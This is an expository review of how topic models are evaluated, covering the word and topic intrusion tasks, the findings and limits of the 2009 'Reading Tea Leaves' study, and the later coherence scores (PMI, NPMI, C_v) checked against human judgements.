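A simpler method is to show people a topic and ask how coherent it is, as Newman and colleagues did in 2010 with a three-point scale. But each rater has to decide what "coherent" means and how good a topic must be to earn the middle score. Raters may also be too generous, because a person may be able to find some meaning in any group of words, as *In Search of Coherence and Consensus* (Morstatter and Liu, 2018) acknowledges.

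Word intrusion avoids the need to define coherence. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, call it a "behavioral" test because it measures what people can do with a topic rather than their opinion of it. Each question has an answer fixed in advance, and the success rate from guessing is known. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, add that rating scales can be unintuitive, which makes ratings inconsistent between people and even for the same person.

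In practice the two methods usually agree about which models are better. Lau and colleagues collected ratings for the topics from the 2009 study and compared them with the original word intrusion answers. Across the nine models trained on each collection, the average rating and average model precision had a correlation of 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.92 for the *New York Times*. For individual topics, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.64. Some of the topics on which the methods disagreed show why (both scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1):

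| Words shown, including the intruder | Rating without the intruder | Word intrusion score |
|---|---|---|
| business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| census, ethnic, female, male, population, village | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist | 0.14 | 1.00 |

In the first topic, people tended to pick "loch", which was one of the topic's own words, and overlooked the intruder because the other words fitted together so well. In the second, the intruder was "village", which also suits a topic about population. In the third, the topic was incoherent, but the intruder was so different from the other words that everyone found it.

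A single topic's score depends heavily on its worst word and on which intruder was drawn. Much of this luck averages out over many topics, so word intrusion is better suited to comparing models than to deciding which topics to discard. Before discarding a topic, a researcher should at least check which words people chose as intruders.

### Words that people never see

The five topic words shown in a word intrusion question are a small part of the topic. In an example of LDA output from Morstatter and Liu, the top words of a sports topic are "season", "game", "home", "start" and "hit", with probabilities of 2.0%, 1.8%, 1.5%, 1.2% and 1.0%, or 7.5% in total. Held-out likelihood also depends on the other 92.5%, so a model can improve its predictions a great deal without changing anything that people see in the question. Both tasks can also miss words that don't fit a topic. The "Education" topic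 that Blei and colleagues printed in 2003 would look fine in either task, because the names of Haitian presidents come after the eighth word.

The cutoff also makes the results somewhat arbitrary. Ying and colleagues found that topic intrusion results were sensitive to which words were in the top eight. For word intrusion, they drew words at random from the top 20, favouring the more probable ones, instead of always using the same few. *Words Alone*, an article on topic models in the humanities, uses geographical data to illustrate the same problem with naming topics from their top five to ten words.

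Model precision measures how far the intruder is from the topic, but it does not directly measure how close the topic's displayed words are to one another. Morstatter and Liu compare a finance topic ("trading", "market", "exchange", "stock" and "nyse", with the intruder "cosmonaut") with a language topic ("language", "english", "word", "greek" and "century", with the intruder "drew"). People can find the intruder in both, although "century" fits its topic less well than any of the finance words fit theirs. Asking people to choose two words instead of one reveals the difference, because many of them make the same second choice in the language topic.

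Morstatter and Liu also tested lists of randomly drawn words. Most scored badly, as they should, but the list "maps", "resource", "visual", "manifestation" and "seem" scored well with "can" as the intruder. People mostly chose "can" or "seem", and "can" happened to be the answer counted as correct. Morstatter and Liu concluded that high model precision is necessary for a good topic but not sufficient.

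### Missing and duplicated topics

Both tasks test only the topics a model has. If a newspaper archive covers sport, cookery and politics, but a model has clear topics only for sport and cookery, people could still find every intruder in the word intrusion task and give the model a perfect score. The topic intrusion score might fall, because none of the topics would suit a political article and people would have to guess, but the score would not identify the cause. Held-out likelihood does penalize the gap, because the model would predict political articles badly.

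The tasks can also miss duplicate topics. If a model contains three copies of a good cookery topic, each copy will do as well in word intrusion as the original, because the intruder must have a low probability in the topic shown and so can't be a top word from one of its copies. In topic intrusion, duplicates can unfairly lower the model's score. One copy may have a high weight in a recipe while another has a low weight and becomes the intruder, even though its words fit the recipe just as well. Hoyle and colleagues dealt with redundancy separately, by discarding models with highly redundant topics before they asked people about the rest.

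Topics that are related but not identical cause the opposite problem in word intrusion, because their words make intruders that are hard to spot. To check their workers, Morstatter and Liu made topics by hand from words strongly associated with a single field, such as sports news. They expected these topics to be the easiest, but ordinary LDA topics scored higher, probably because the intruders in the handmade topics came from the same field as the other words. A topic's score thus depends partly on the rest of the model, and a model that divides one subject finely may score worse than one whose topics have little in common.

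### The reader's knowledge

Mechanical Turk workers are usually not the people who will use a topic model. Hoyle and colleagues tested a *New York Times* topic with the words "bedroom", "room", "bath", "taxes", "year" and "market", and only 23% of people found the intruder, not much more than the 17% expected from guessing. The topic makes sense to someone who knows that the newspaper prints property listings. For a topic drawn from the newspaper's death notices, 23% of people also found the intruder.

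Unfamiliar words have a similar effect. Hoyle and colleagues asked people whether they knew the words in each question. People said they did more than 90% of the time for two of the three models, but about 70% of the time for the third, a neural model with more specialized topics. Excluding answers from people who didn't know the words raised the third model's scores substantially. A low score may therefore reflect who answered the questions more than the quality of the topic.

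Finding an intruder is also easier than saying what a topic is about. Hingmire and colleagues discuss two topics from a survey on immigration that share five of their ten listed words, including "deport" and "illeg" (short for "illegal"). The original researchers interpreted one as jail followed by deportation and the other as deportation without prison. Finding an intruder in both lists would not help anyone check that distinction. In their own study, Hingmire and colleagues showed people with experience of software design a topic containing "lock", "thread", "process" and "transactions". One person named it "Operating Systems" and another thought it was about managing databases, though both would probably have spotted an intruder from a topic about cookery.

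## What the Reading Tea Leaves study found, and how firmly

Chang and colleagues used the two intrusion tasks to test 18 topic models. They trained LDA, pLSI and the CTM with 50, 100 and 150 topics on each of two collections, 8,447 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Models that predicted unseen articles better often had topics that people found harder to understand. This is good evidence that a higher likelihood does not guarantee readable topics, but much weaker evidence that improving the likelihood makes topics less readable, because other things also differed between the models.

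### The models and the workers

Besides proper nouns, Chang and colleagues removed stop words (very common words such as "the") and any word that occurred in fewer than five documents. This left about a million words of newspaper text, with a vocabulary of 8,269, and three million words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 15,273. They trained each model on 80% of the documents in its collection and tested it on the other 20%.

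According to slides they presented in December 2009, Chang and colleagues tested 50 topics and 100 documents for each of the 18 models, with eight Mechanical Turk workers answering each question. That makes 7,200 answers for word intrusion and 14,400 for topic intrusion. Workers earned between 7 and 15 cents for a job of ten questions, so the answers cost roughly $150 to $325 in total.

### Which model predicted best

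Chang and colleagues compared the models' predictions by calculating the average log probability per word in the test articles. For LDA with 50 topics on the *Times*, this was −7.3214, which corresponds to a perplexity of exp(7.3214), or about 1,512. They also calculated a predictive rank. For each test article, they sorted the vocabulary by the probability the model gave each word, then averaged the positions of the words that occurred. Lower is better for both perplexity and predictive rank. The table gives each model's perplexity, with its predictive rank in brackets.

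| Collection and topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Times*, 50 | 1,512 (784) | 1,531 (789) | 1,538 (796) |
| *Times*, 100 | 1,445 (778) | 1,429 (762) | 1,456 (785) |
| *Times*, 150 | 1,405 (777) | 1,403 (756) | 1,392 (770) |
| Wikipedia, 50 | 1,855 (962) | 1,869 (937) | 1,878 (976) |
| Wikipedia, 100 | 1,742 (936) | 1,700 (880) | 1,763 (952) |
| Wikipedia, 150 | 1,680 (930) | 1,615 (852) | 1,695 (945) |

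A model that gave every word the same probability would have a perplexity of 8,269 on the *Times* and 15,273 on Wikipedia, so all 18 models had learned a great deal. Chang and colleagues wrote that the CTM generally performs best, followed by LDA and then pLSI. This fairly describes the ranks, where the CTM leads in five of the six rows, but it leads in only three rows for perplexity. LDA has the best perplexity with 50 topics in both collections, and pLSI has the best with 150 topics on the *Times*.

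The differences in perplexity are also small. With the number of topics fixed, no two models are more than 5% apart, and on the *Times* with 150 topics, LDA and the CTM differ by 0.1%. In *Rethinking LDA*, Wallach and colleagues lowered LDA's perplexity by 5% by changing a prior, and Asuncion and colleagues found that separate runs of one algorithm commonly varied by about 10 points. Those figures come from other collections and scoring methods, so they are only a rough guide. But Chang and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so it is hard to know which of the smaller gaps would reappear.

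### What people made of the topics

In word intrusion, LDA did best in most settings and the CTM did worst. pLSI's scores fell as the number of topics rose, and Chang and colleagues suggested that overfitting might be why. Average model precision ranged from roughly 0.65 to 0.80, compared with 0.17 for guessing, so people usually found the intruder whichever model the topic came from.

Topics within a single model varied much more than the averages did. In the 50-topic LDA model of the *Times*, "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" were easy to recognise as a group. The worst example was the topic about legislation, where seven of eight people rejected "taxis", a word from the topic, instead of the planted word. Two topics fell in between. One was "fireplace", "garage", "house", "kitchen" and "list", which probably came from property listings. The other was "americans",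 "japanese", "jewish", "states" and "terrorist", whose words relate to nationality and politics but have no obvious single subject.

Chang and colleagues also checked whether simple properties of the words could explain the scores. People did somewhat worse on topics whose words have many meanings. Model precision had a Spearman (rank) correlation of −0.235 with the number of senses listed in WordNet, a database of English words, and only 0.109 with a measure of how similar the words are in meaning. Both correlations are far too weak for either measure to replace the human answers.

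LDA and pLSI generally did better than the CTM in topic intrusion as well. A document's score also depended partly on the document itself. With the 50-topic LDA model of Wikipedia, the article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, scored near the maximum of 0, while "Book" was at the low end of a scale that went down to about −3.5. "Book" discusses history, science and commerce, and people's judgements of which topics belonged to it differed from the model's assignments. With any model, it would be hard to sum up such an article in three topics that a reader would recognise from the opening lines.

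Chang and colleagues plotted the average human scores against likelihood, with a separate trend line for each type of model. For word intrusion, the lines sloped downwards, so higher likelihood went with lower model precision. For topic intrusion, the scores for LDA and pLSI barely changed with the number of topics, and only the CTM had a clear negative relationship. So the claim that better prediction accompanies worse assignment of topics to documents depends on one type of model.

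### The number of topics affects both scores

Each trend line covers one type of model on one collection, so it is fitted to just three points, for 50, 100 and 150 topics. Adding topics improved the likelihood in every case. Going from 50 to 150 topics lowered perplexity by 7% to 14%, more than any difference between types of model. Adding topics can also make word intrusion harder, because when a model divides subjects more finely, the intruder is more likely to come from a neighbouring subject.

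Adding topics could thus raise likelihood and lower model precision without either score affecting the other. Chang and colleagues interpreted the trend this way, as a sign that finer topics are less useful to people. The lines don't show what would happen if likelihood improved while the number of topics stayed the same.

Comparing different models with the same number of topics avoids this problem but leaves few comparisons. With 50 topics, LDA had better perplexity than the CTM in both collections, so if people also preferred LDA's topics, perplexity and human judgement agreed. The CTM had better perplexity in the other four settings, by 0.1% and 1.1% on the *Times* and by 2.4% and 3.9% on Wikipedia. The clearest disagreement is on Wikipedia with 150 topics, where the CTM's predictive rank was also much better, at 852 against LDA's 930.

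Perplexity agrees more closely with human judgements in the comparison between LDA and pLSI. LDA predicted better in five of the six settings, and it also did best at word intrusion in most of them. The disagreement between perplexity and human judgements across types of model therefore comes almost entirely from the CTM.

How finely extra topics divide a subject depends partly on the prior. In *Rethinking LDA*, Wallach and colleagues followed the largest topic of a 25-topic model of patent abstracts as they increased the number of topics to 100. With an asymmetric prior, 80% of that topic's words stayed within seven topics, while a symmetric prior scattered them across many more. The asymmetric model with 100 topics was closer to its 25-topic version than the symmetric model with 50 topics was to its own. Chang and colleagues used a symmetric prior for LDA, so the decline they observed may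 be steeper than it would be with a better prior, though neither study tested this with readers.

### Training and scoring

Chang and colleagues also used different algorithms to train the models. They trained pLSI with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the topic of each word and updating the model, and trained LDA and the CTM with variational inference. A difference in human scores could therefore come from the model's assumptions, the training algorithm or the settings. The slides list "inference techniques" and hyperparameters as subjects for future work.

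"Reading Tea Leaves" fixed LDA's hyperparameter α at 1 for every number of topics and used the same amount of smoothing for pLSI. In effect, this adds one imaginary word per topic to each document. The average *Times* article had only about 120 words left after filtering, so with 150 topics the imaginary words outnumbered the real ones. The choice may have been reasonable, since Asuncion and colleagues tried values of α up to 1 and found that variational inference needs more smoothing than other methods. But because α was not tuned, we cannot know how well LDA could have predicted these articles, or whether tuning would have changed its topics.

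Settings can affect readability, as the prior in *Rethinking LDA* does. *Sparse Stochastic Inference for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2012) describes another example, η, which smooths the words within each topic. With too little smoothing, a tiny increase in a word's weight in a topic can cause the algorithm to assign nearly every later occurrence of the word to that topic, so accidents early in training become permanent. With η at 0.1, a common value for variational inference, many topics were "visibly nonsensical". That result comes from a different training algorithm, so it does not explain the 2009 scores, but it shows that a single setting can greatly change the readability of an LDA model.

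The likelihoods have a further weakness, because Chang and colleagues estimated each test article's topic proportions from the whole article and then scored the same words. This can favour a model that adapts easily to the text over one that predicts it, as the earlier example with single-word topics showed. Asuncion and colleagues avoided the problem by using document completion.

The results for pLSI suggest that the scoring method mattered. In the 2003 LDA paper, pLSI could not refit its topic proportions, and its perplexity was enormous. With refitting and smoothing in the 2009 study, it was within 2% of LDA in every setting and beat both other models once. Some of the improvement from 50 to 150 topics may also come from the scoring, since each extra topic adds a proportion to fit. The imaginary words limit this effect for LDA and pLSI, so its size is hard to guess.

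The likelihoods are still a reasonable measure of how well each model can describe an article it has already been given, but a less reliable measure of how well it predicts new words. They rose with the number of topics in all six cases and mostly agreed with earlier results.

### Why the CTM may have scored badly

The CTM was designed to represent topics that occur together. Chang and colleagues point out that this may have disadvantaged it in word intrusion, where intruders from closely related topics are hard to spot.

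Even a small share of such questions would matter. Suppose people find 80% of ordinary intruders but can only guess when the intruder comes from a related topic. If a tenth of the questions are of this kind, average model precision is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.74. That drop of 0.06 is large, given that the best and worst models differed by only about 0.15.

Topic intrusion has a different problem. The topic log odds penalize mistakes more heavily when the intruder's weight is very small. The imaginary words in LDA and pLSI keep weights from falling too far. In an average *Times* article with 50 topics, a topic that accounts for none of the words still has a weight of about 1/170, or 0.6%. The CTM has no such minimum, so its unused topics can have weights much closer to zero, and the same wrong answer can lower its score more. Chang and colleagues did not report how often people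 found the intruding topic, which would have shown whether the CTM's documents were harder to match with their topics.

### Eight people per question

Hoyle and colleagues later calculated how many people a study like this needs. They simulated two models with 50 topics each, one with four fewer coherent topics than the other. Using the 2009 data as a rough guide, they assumed a person finds the intruder 85% of the time when a topic is coherent and one time in six when it is not. The expected difference in model precision is then 4/50 × (0.85 − 1/6), or about 0.055.

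They wanted a 90% chance of detecting this difference with a one-sided test at the 5% significance level. Their simulation suggested 25 people per topic for word intrusion and 15 for ratings, but they adopted 15 as the minimum for both tasks. Under the same assumptions, a study with eight people per topic would detect the difference a little less than half the time.

The main risk of collecting too few answers is missing real differences between models, but two similar models can also end up in the wrong order by chance. Each trend line relies on just three averages. Adding participants would not remove all of this uncertainty, because participants saw only 50 topics from each model, a third of the topics in the largest models. If the model precision of individual topics has a standard deviation of 0.25, an average over 50 of 150 topics has a standard error of about 0.03, however many people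 answer. Chang and colleagues reported no significance tests for the differences between models.

Lau and colleagues found that average model precision agreed closely with people's ratings of the same topics, which is somewhat reassuring. Badly chosen intruders can't affect ratings, so the overall pattern of scores is unlikely to be just an effect of the task or of chance in the original answers. However, the agreement is across all nine models for each collection, so it doesn't show how much of the CTM's disadvantage was real. Hoyle and colleagues also consider this comparison underpowered because it relied on the original eight answers per topic.

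### The strong claim and the weak claim

People have drawn two conclusions from the study. The weaker one is that a model with higher likelihood can have less understandable topics, so likelihood alone is not a safe way to choose a model. The stronger one is that improving likelihood tends to make topics less understandable.

Chang and colleagues made both claims. Their abstract says that models with better likelihood "may infer less semantically meaningful topics", which is the weak claim. In the discussion, they wrote that traditional metrics are "negatively correlated" with their measures of topic quality, which is closer to the strong one. In their slides, they claimed only that higher likelihood does not equal higher interpretability, either within a type of model or across types. Boyd-Graber kept this wording in *Topic Models*, a later set of lecture slides, and warned that how one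 computes the likelihood matters too. The stronger version still appeared in 2021, when Hoyle and colleagues, who included Boyd-Graber, summarized the study as showing that perplexity "negatively correlates with human evaluations of topic quality".

The strong claim does not hold as a general rule. Within each type of model, the study cannot separate the effect of likelihood from that of the number of topics. Across types, the negative relationship depends on the CTM, whose human scores may be too low for reasons unrelated to its topics. *Rethinking LDA* also gives a plausible counterexample, because its asymmetric prior seemed to improve both likelihood and readability.

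The strong claim also can't be true across the full range of models. A model with randomly chosen topics would predict badly and its topics would make no sense, so training must at first improve both its predictions and its topics. The 2009 study compared models that were already fairly good and close together in likelihood. In speech recognition, too, perplexity tracked word errors well across a wide range of models but could fail to separate two good ones. The slides list the "shape of likelihood / interpretability curve" as a question for future work, and three points per model are too few to draw it.

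The weak claim still holds despite these objections, because it requires only that choosing by likelihood sometimes leads to less understandable topics. Choosing the number of topics is one such case. In *Rethinking LDA*, Wallach and colleagues describe optimizing that number by held-out probability as standard practice. Someone who did this with the 2009 models would have picked 150 topics every time, although the trend lines suggest that people found topics from smaller models easier to understand. It doesn't matter here whether likelihood or the number of topics caused the decline, because choosing by likelihood would have led to the larger model either way.

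This means that the likelihood could not show whether 50 topics would have been a better choice. It does not prove that 50 would have been better, because a historian looking for articles about a particular court case might prefer 150 narrow topics, even if some are hard for a stranger to recognise.

### The recommendation

Chang and colleagues advised developers of topic models to concentrate on "real-world task performance rather than optimizing likelihood-based measures", and the conclusion of their talk included the advice "Measure what you care about". This is good advice even if one rejects the strong claim, but the intrusion tasks only partly follow it. Finding planted words is closer to what a reader does with a topic than held-out likelihood is, but it is still a proxy for searching or exploring an archive.

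The study's positive result often gets less attention than the disagreement between likelihood and human judgement. People found most of the intruding words, and Chang and colleagues took this and the topic intrusion results as support for using topics to explore document collections. Before 2009, researchers had mostly assumed that this worked. Chang and colleagues also suggested building human judgement into the training of topic models, or finding a way to compute a substitute for it, which would spare researchers from recruiting new workers for every model.

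## Coherence scores replace perplexity and meet the same problem, 2010 to 2026

Within a year of *Reading Tea Leaves*, researchers had developed coherence scores, an automatic substitute for its human judges that measures how often a topic's top words occur near each other in ordinary text. The scores agreed well with people's ratings of the topic models of the time, and most papers on new topic models came to report them. The agreement weakened as the models and texts changed, but developers of new models rarely checked whether the scores still matched human ratings.

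### Counting words that occur together

In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) followed the example of machine translation, where automatic scores that agreed with human judges had made large-scale testing possible. They trained LDA on 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books, and asked people to rate topics from 1 to 3. Every rater gave a 3 to a topic that began "space", "earth", "moon" and "science", and a 1 to one that began "king", "bond", "berry" and "bill".

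They then tried to predict these ratings automatically. Their most consistent method used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

P(a) is the share of ten-word windows of Wikipedia text that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. A topic's top ten words form 45 pairs, and the topic's score is the mean or median of their PMI values. For the news topics, the median had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, almost the same as the correlation of 0.79 among the raters. The best method based on WordNet reached only 0.38.

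PMI tends to favour rare words. Lau and colleagues give the example of two Wikipedia topics that both got the top rating from people. On a scale from 0 to 1, "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" had a PMI score of 0.61, but "album, band, music, release, song" had only 0.37. "Album" occurs about eleven times as often as "cell" in the text they used for counting. Normalized PMI, or NPMI, reduces the bias by dividing by another logarithm:

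NPMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] / −log P(a, b)

NPMI is 1 for two words that occur only together, 0 for unrelated words and −1 for words that never occur together. If two words each occur in 1% of windows, they would occur together in 0.01% of windows by chance. If they actually occur together in 0.5%, that is 50 times as often as expected. Dividing the logarithm of 50 (3.91) by −log 0.005 (5.30) gives an NPMI of 0.74. The two topics above had NPMI scores of 0.59 and 0.56.

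Some of the bias towards rare words remains. If the two words each occur in only 0.01% of windows, and again share half of them, their NPMI rises to 0.86. Programs also add a small constant, often 10⁻¹², to the joint probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Lim and Lauw (2024) warn in *Aligning Human and Computational Coherence Evaluations* that researchers have underestimated the effect of this constant. With it, two words that never occur together score −0.67 instead of −1 if each occurs in 1% of windows, and −0.33 if each occurs in 0.01%.

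Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, proposed a score that needs only the documents used for training:

coherence = Σ log [ (D(a, b) + 1) / D(b) ]

D(b) is the number of documents that contain word b, and D(a, b) is the number that contain both a and b. The sum covers every pair of the topic's top words, and b is the more probable word in each pair. In a collection of medical research abstracts, 487 contained "aging" and 53 of those also contained "lifespan", so this pair contributes log(54/487), or −2.2. No abstract contained both "aging" and "globin", a blood protein, so that pair contributes log(1/487), or −6.2. All three words were near the top of one topic, which mixed ageing with blood diseases and had one of the lowest scores.

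Two experts from a US neurological research institute judged 148 topics from this collection and called 90 of them good. A randomly chosen good topic has a higher coherence score than a randomly chosen topic from the rest 87% of the time, compared with 64% for PMI. Mimno and colleagues also gave the topics to ten other experts as a word intrusion task, but the results were worse than the coherence score at predicting which topics the first two experts had called bad.

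The main reason was "chained" topics, the experts' term for topics that join separate subjects through a shared word, as "acids" joins "fatty" and "nucleic". One such topic combined cannabis compounds with an unrelated protein through the word "receptor", but eight of the ten experts still found the intruder, "virus". In this case, an automatic score agreed with one human judgement better than another human test did.

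### Whole models and single topics

Lau and colleagues tested the scores on the topics from the 2009 study. For each of the nine models per collection, they averaged the NPMI scores of its topics and compared the result with the average human rating. The correlation was 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.98 for the *New York Times*. With the original word intrusion answers, it was 0.93 and 0.87. They also trained a program to find the intruders itself from co-occurrence counts, and its success rate had a correlation of 0.95 and 0.91 with people's. (Later researchers gave this task to large language models.)

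For single topics, NPMI correlated with the ratings at 0.64 and 0.74, and with word intrusion at 0.56 and 0.63. One person's ratings correlated at about 0.63 with the average of the others, so NPMI predicted the average rating at least as well as another rater would have. But on word intrusion, two groups of people agreed with each other better (0.74 and 0.77) than the program agreed with people (0.55 to 0.65).

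The correlations are higher for whole models because averaging removes most of the errors on individual topics. This can make a poor score look good. Suppose models differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and both the score and people's answers reflect this difference. Within each model, the two vary independently from topic to topic, each with a standard deviation of 5. Across single topics, the correlation is 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04, so the score can't be used to tell a good topic from a bad one. Averaging over 100 topics reduces the unrelated variance from 25 to 0.25, which raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80.

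A high correlation between averages therefore shows that a score detects whatever distinguishes the models in the test. The nine models were three types in three sizes, so a score could do well largely by ranking the CTM below the other two types. Even if the models counted as nine independent observations, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.98. Such a correlation was reasonable evidence for using NPMI to compare similar models, but weak evidence for using it on a new type. Small changes to a score could also matter. Without normalization, PMI's correlation with the average ratings was only 0.49 for the Wikipedia models, although it was 0.97 for the *Times* models.

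### A search through 237,912 scores

All these scores require a topic's words to occur together. But the names of two competing car makers may rarely occur in the same passage, even though both often occur near "road" and "speed". In 2013, Aletras and Stevenson proposed comparing words by the other words they occur with. Röder, Both and Hinneburg (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures*, broke the existing scores into components and tested 237,912 combinations and settings. They compared the results with six sets of human ratings, including the two that Lau and colleagues had collected for the 2009 topics.

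The winner, C_v, works as follows:

1. Move a 110-word window through a reference text, such as Wikipedia, and record which of the topic's top words occur in each position.
2. For each top word, list its NPMI with every top word, including itself.
3. Add these lists together to get one list for the whole topic.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between each word's list and the topic's list. This is 1 when the lists are proportional and lower when they differ.
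5. Average the similarities.

C_v gives a topic of ten unrelated words a score of 1/√10, or about 0.32, because each word's list contains a 1 for the word itself and zeros elsewhere. NPMI would give the same topic a score of zero. The five worst topics in a 200-topic LDA model of Wikipedia had C_v scores between 0.27 and 0.35, about the same as unrelated words. The best topic, which began "company", "sell" and "corporation", scored 0.94.

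With Wikipedia as the reference text, C_v's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.65 for NPMI and 0.60 for PMI. Mimno and colleagues' score reached only 0.36, although it had clearly beaten PMI on their medical topics. Röder and colleagues left out each of the six data sets in turn to check that C_v's lead did not depend on any one of them, and C_v or a close variant always came first.

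C_v lost its lead when Xing, Paul and Carenini collected new ratings of 300 LDA topics from three collections for *Evaluating Topic Quality with Posterior Variability* (2019). Its average correlation with these ratings was 0.25, while NPMI's was 0.62. On topics from 20 Newsgroups, Röder and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.86 for C_v, but Xing and colleagues found 0.13. The two studies used different topics, raters and text preparation, and Xing and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the drop. A new type of model can't explain it, since all 300 topics came from ordinary LDA. By searching through so many candidates, Röder and colleagues may have found a score that suited the original ratings unusually well.

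Xing and colleagues got a higher correlation, 0.72, using a measure that ignores the topic's words. Gibbs sampling produces many slightly different estimates of how much of a document belongs to a topic, and the measure is how much the steadiness of these estimates varies across documents. For a good topic, the estimates are steady in documents about its subject and less steady elsewhere, while for a poor topic they are unsteady almost everywhere.

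### Forty papers without human evaluation

By this time, many new topic models used neural networks, and their developers relied on coherence scores to show that the models were better than LDA. Hoyle and colleagues examined forty papers on such models. All claimed more coherent topics, but none had asked people to evaluate the topics. Only 28% of the papers to which this applied named the reference text used for their coherence score, and only 13% had tuned all the models they compared. Several papers calculated NPMI with whole documents as windows, a setting that nobody had checked against human judgement.

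Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing test on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, comparing LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM. D-VAE is similar to LDA but does not require a topic's word weights to form a probability distribution. ETM builds its topics from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. For each model and collection, they tried 164 settings and kept the version with the highest NPMI, as a developer might.

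D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI score, and LDA was clearly second. In the human evaluations, D-VAE did better in word intrusion, but LDA was rated higher. People found between 70% and 80% of the intruders, and the average ratings were all between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3. The three models may still differ in quality, but the human results showed no gaps as large as those in NPMI.

Across single topics, NPMI and C_v had correlations of 0.17 to 0.48 with human judgements, depending on the task, the collection and the reference text. All were statistically significant, but this only shows that the relationship was probably not zero. A developer needs to know whether a higher average score means a better model, so Hoyle and colleagues tested this directly:

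1. Draw two separate sets of 50 topics from the pool of 150 and treat them as the output of two models.
2. Test whether their coherence scores differ significantly.
3. Test whether the human answers show a corresponding difference.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and calculate how often a significant difference in score had no meaningful counterpart in the human answers.

For NPMI, between 31% and 48% of the significant differences were false in this sense. C_v did better, but about a fifth were false in its best case. NPMI also missed real differences. On Wikipedia topics, when it showed no difference between two sets, the human answers did show a difference more than 70% of the time.

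Rare words explain some of the disagreement. One D-VAE topic consisted of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "inc", "6mo", "earns" and "otc". These occur together constantly and seldom elsewhere, so the topic had an NPMI of 0.56, but people gave it an average rating of 1.6. An LDA topic that began "city", "mayor" and "state" had an NPMI of 0.09 because its words occur in many other contexts, but everyone found the intruder in it and its average rating was 2.5.

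A good topic can get lower ratings from people who don't know its words. D-VAE produced a topic with the words "spore", "basidia" and "hyphae". People who knew the words rated it 2.6, and others rated it 2.1. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who didn't know a topic's words, the highest correlation with the coherence scores rose from 0.48 to 0.59. Unfamiliar words are only part of the problem, because even after this exclusion, about one in six differences was false in the best case.

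Hoyle and colleagues also suspected that word embeddings might give neural models an unfair advantage. Embeddings capture much the same co-occurrence statistics as PMI, so a model that uses them could produce topics with high NPMI without describing the collection well. This is plausible, but their results do not support it, because ETM, which uses embeddings, had the lowest NPMI of the three models.

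### Tweets and philosophy journals

Most tests of coherence scores used newspapers and Wikipedia, but researchers often apply topic models to more specialized text. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, studied tweets about Australian politics, which are short and full of slang and local references. They compared LDA with MetaLDA, a model designed for short texts.

Doogan and Buntine asked people to name topics, as social scientists usually do. They argued that asking whether a topic would be easy to name is less informative, because people are poor at predicting their own performance. Four experts from across the political spectrum each tried to label 780 lists of ten words, and wrote "NA" when they couldn't. Doogan and Buntine counted how many experts could label each topic and how often their labels agreed. Two experts also read the 30 most representative tweets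 for each of 120 topics, to check whether the word list described the tweets the model had assigned to that topic.

Doogan and Buntine compared these results with five coherence scores. For NPMI, they tried Wikipedia, 760,000 Australian news articles and the tweets themselves as reference texts. The scores ranked topics differently from the experts, and they concluded that for some specialized collections, coherence may not identify the best model or the best number of topics. This is not surprising for a score built on encyclopedia articles, which provide little information about political slang. But choosing the number of topics was one of the main reasons people had replaced likelihood with coherence scores.

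Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, found a larger disagreement in another specialized collection, 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. They tested six kinds of model with roughly 10, 25 and 50 topics each. Two of these, BERTopic and Top2Vec, group documents with similar embeddings and then choose words to describe each group. NMF finds topics by factorizing a matrix of word counts. CFMF groups documents by their words, and CFMF-emb is a version that uses embeddings.

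Five philosophy students answered each word intrusion question, which showed four top words and an intruder. The intruder was about as common in the collection as the top words.

| Model | C_v across the three sizes | Rank in word intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72–0.80 | 6th |
| CFMF | 0.69–0.72 | 5th |
| CFMF-emb | 0.67–0.70 | 2nd |
| NMF | 0.59–0.67 | 3rd |
| BERTopic | 0.52–0.62 | 1st |
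| LDA | 0.47–0.55 | 4th |

The students found 90% of the intruders in BERTopic's topics and 69% in Top2Vec's. The rank correlation between C_v and word intrusion across the six models is −0.6, but six models are too few to establish a negative relationship. The confidence intervals were wide, so the order of the models in the middle of the table is uncertain.

Prouteau and colleagues used embeddings to measure how close each intruder's meaning was to the topic's, and found that the questions for BERTopic and Top2Vec were relatively easy. Correcting for this lowered BERTopic's result by 1.35 percentage points but did not change the ranking. The choice of reference text may have contributed to the disagreement. Prouteau and colleagues calculated C_v from the journal articles themselves, whereas Röder and colleagues had usually found better agreement with people when they used Wikipedia. Calculating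 C_v both ways on the same topics could settle this.

Prouteau and colleagues also introduced a task called topic word mixing, which tests whether topics are distinct from one another, something word intrusion does not test. A person sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the questions show the top eight words of one topic, and the other half combine the top four words of two topics. Four of the eight words are in bold. In mixed questions, the bold words all come from one topic, so people don't have to sort the words themselves. In the other questions, the bold words are random. Prouteau and colleagues made the task demanding by combining very similar topics.

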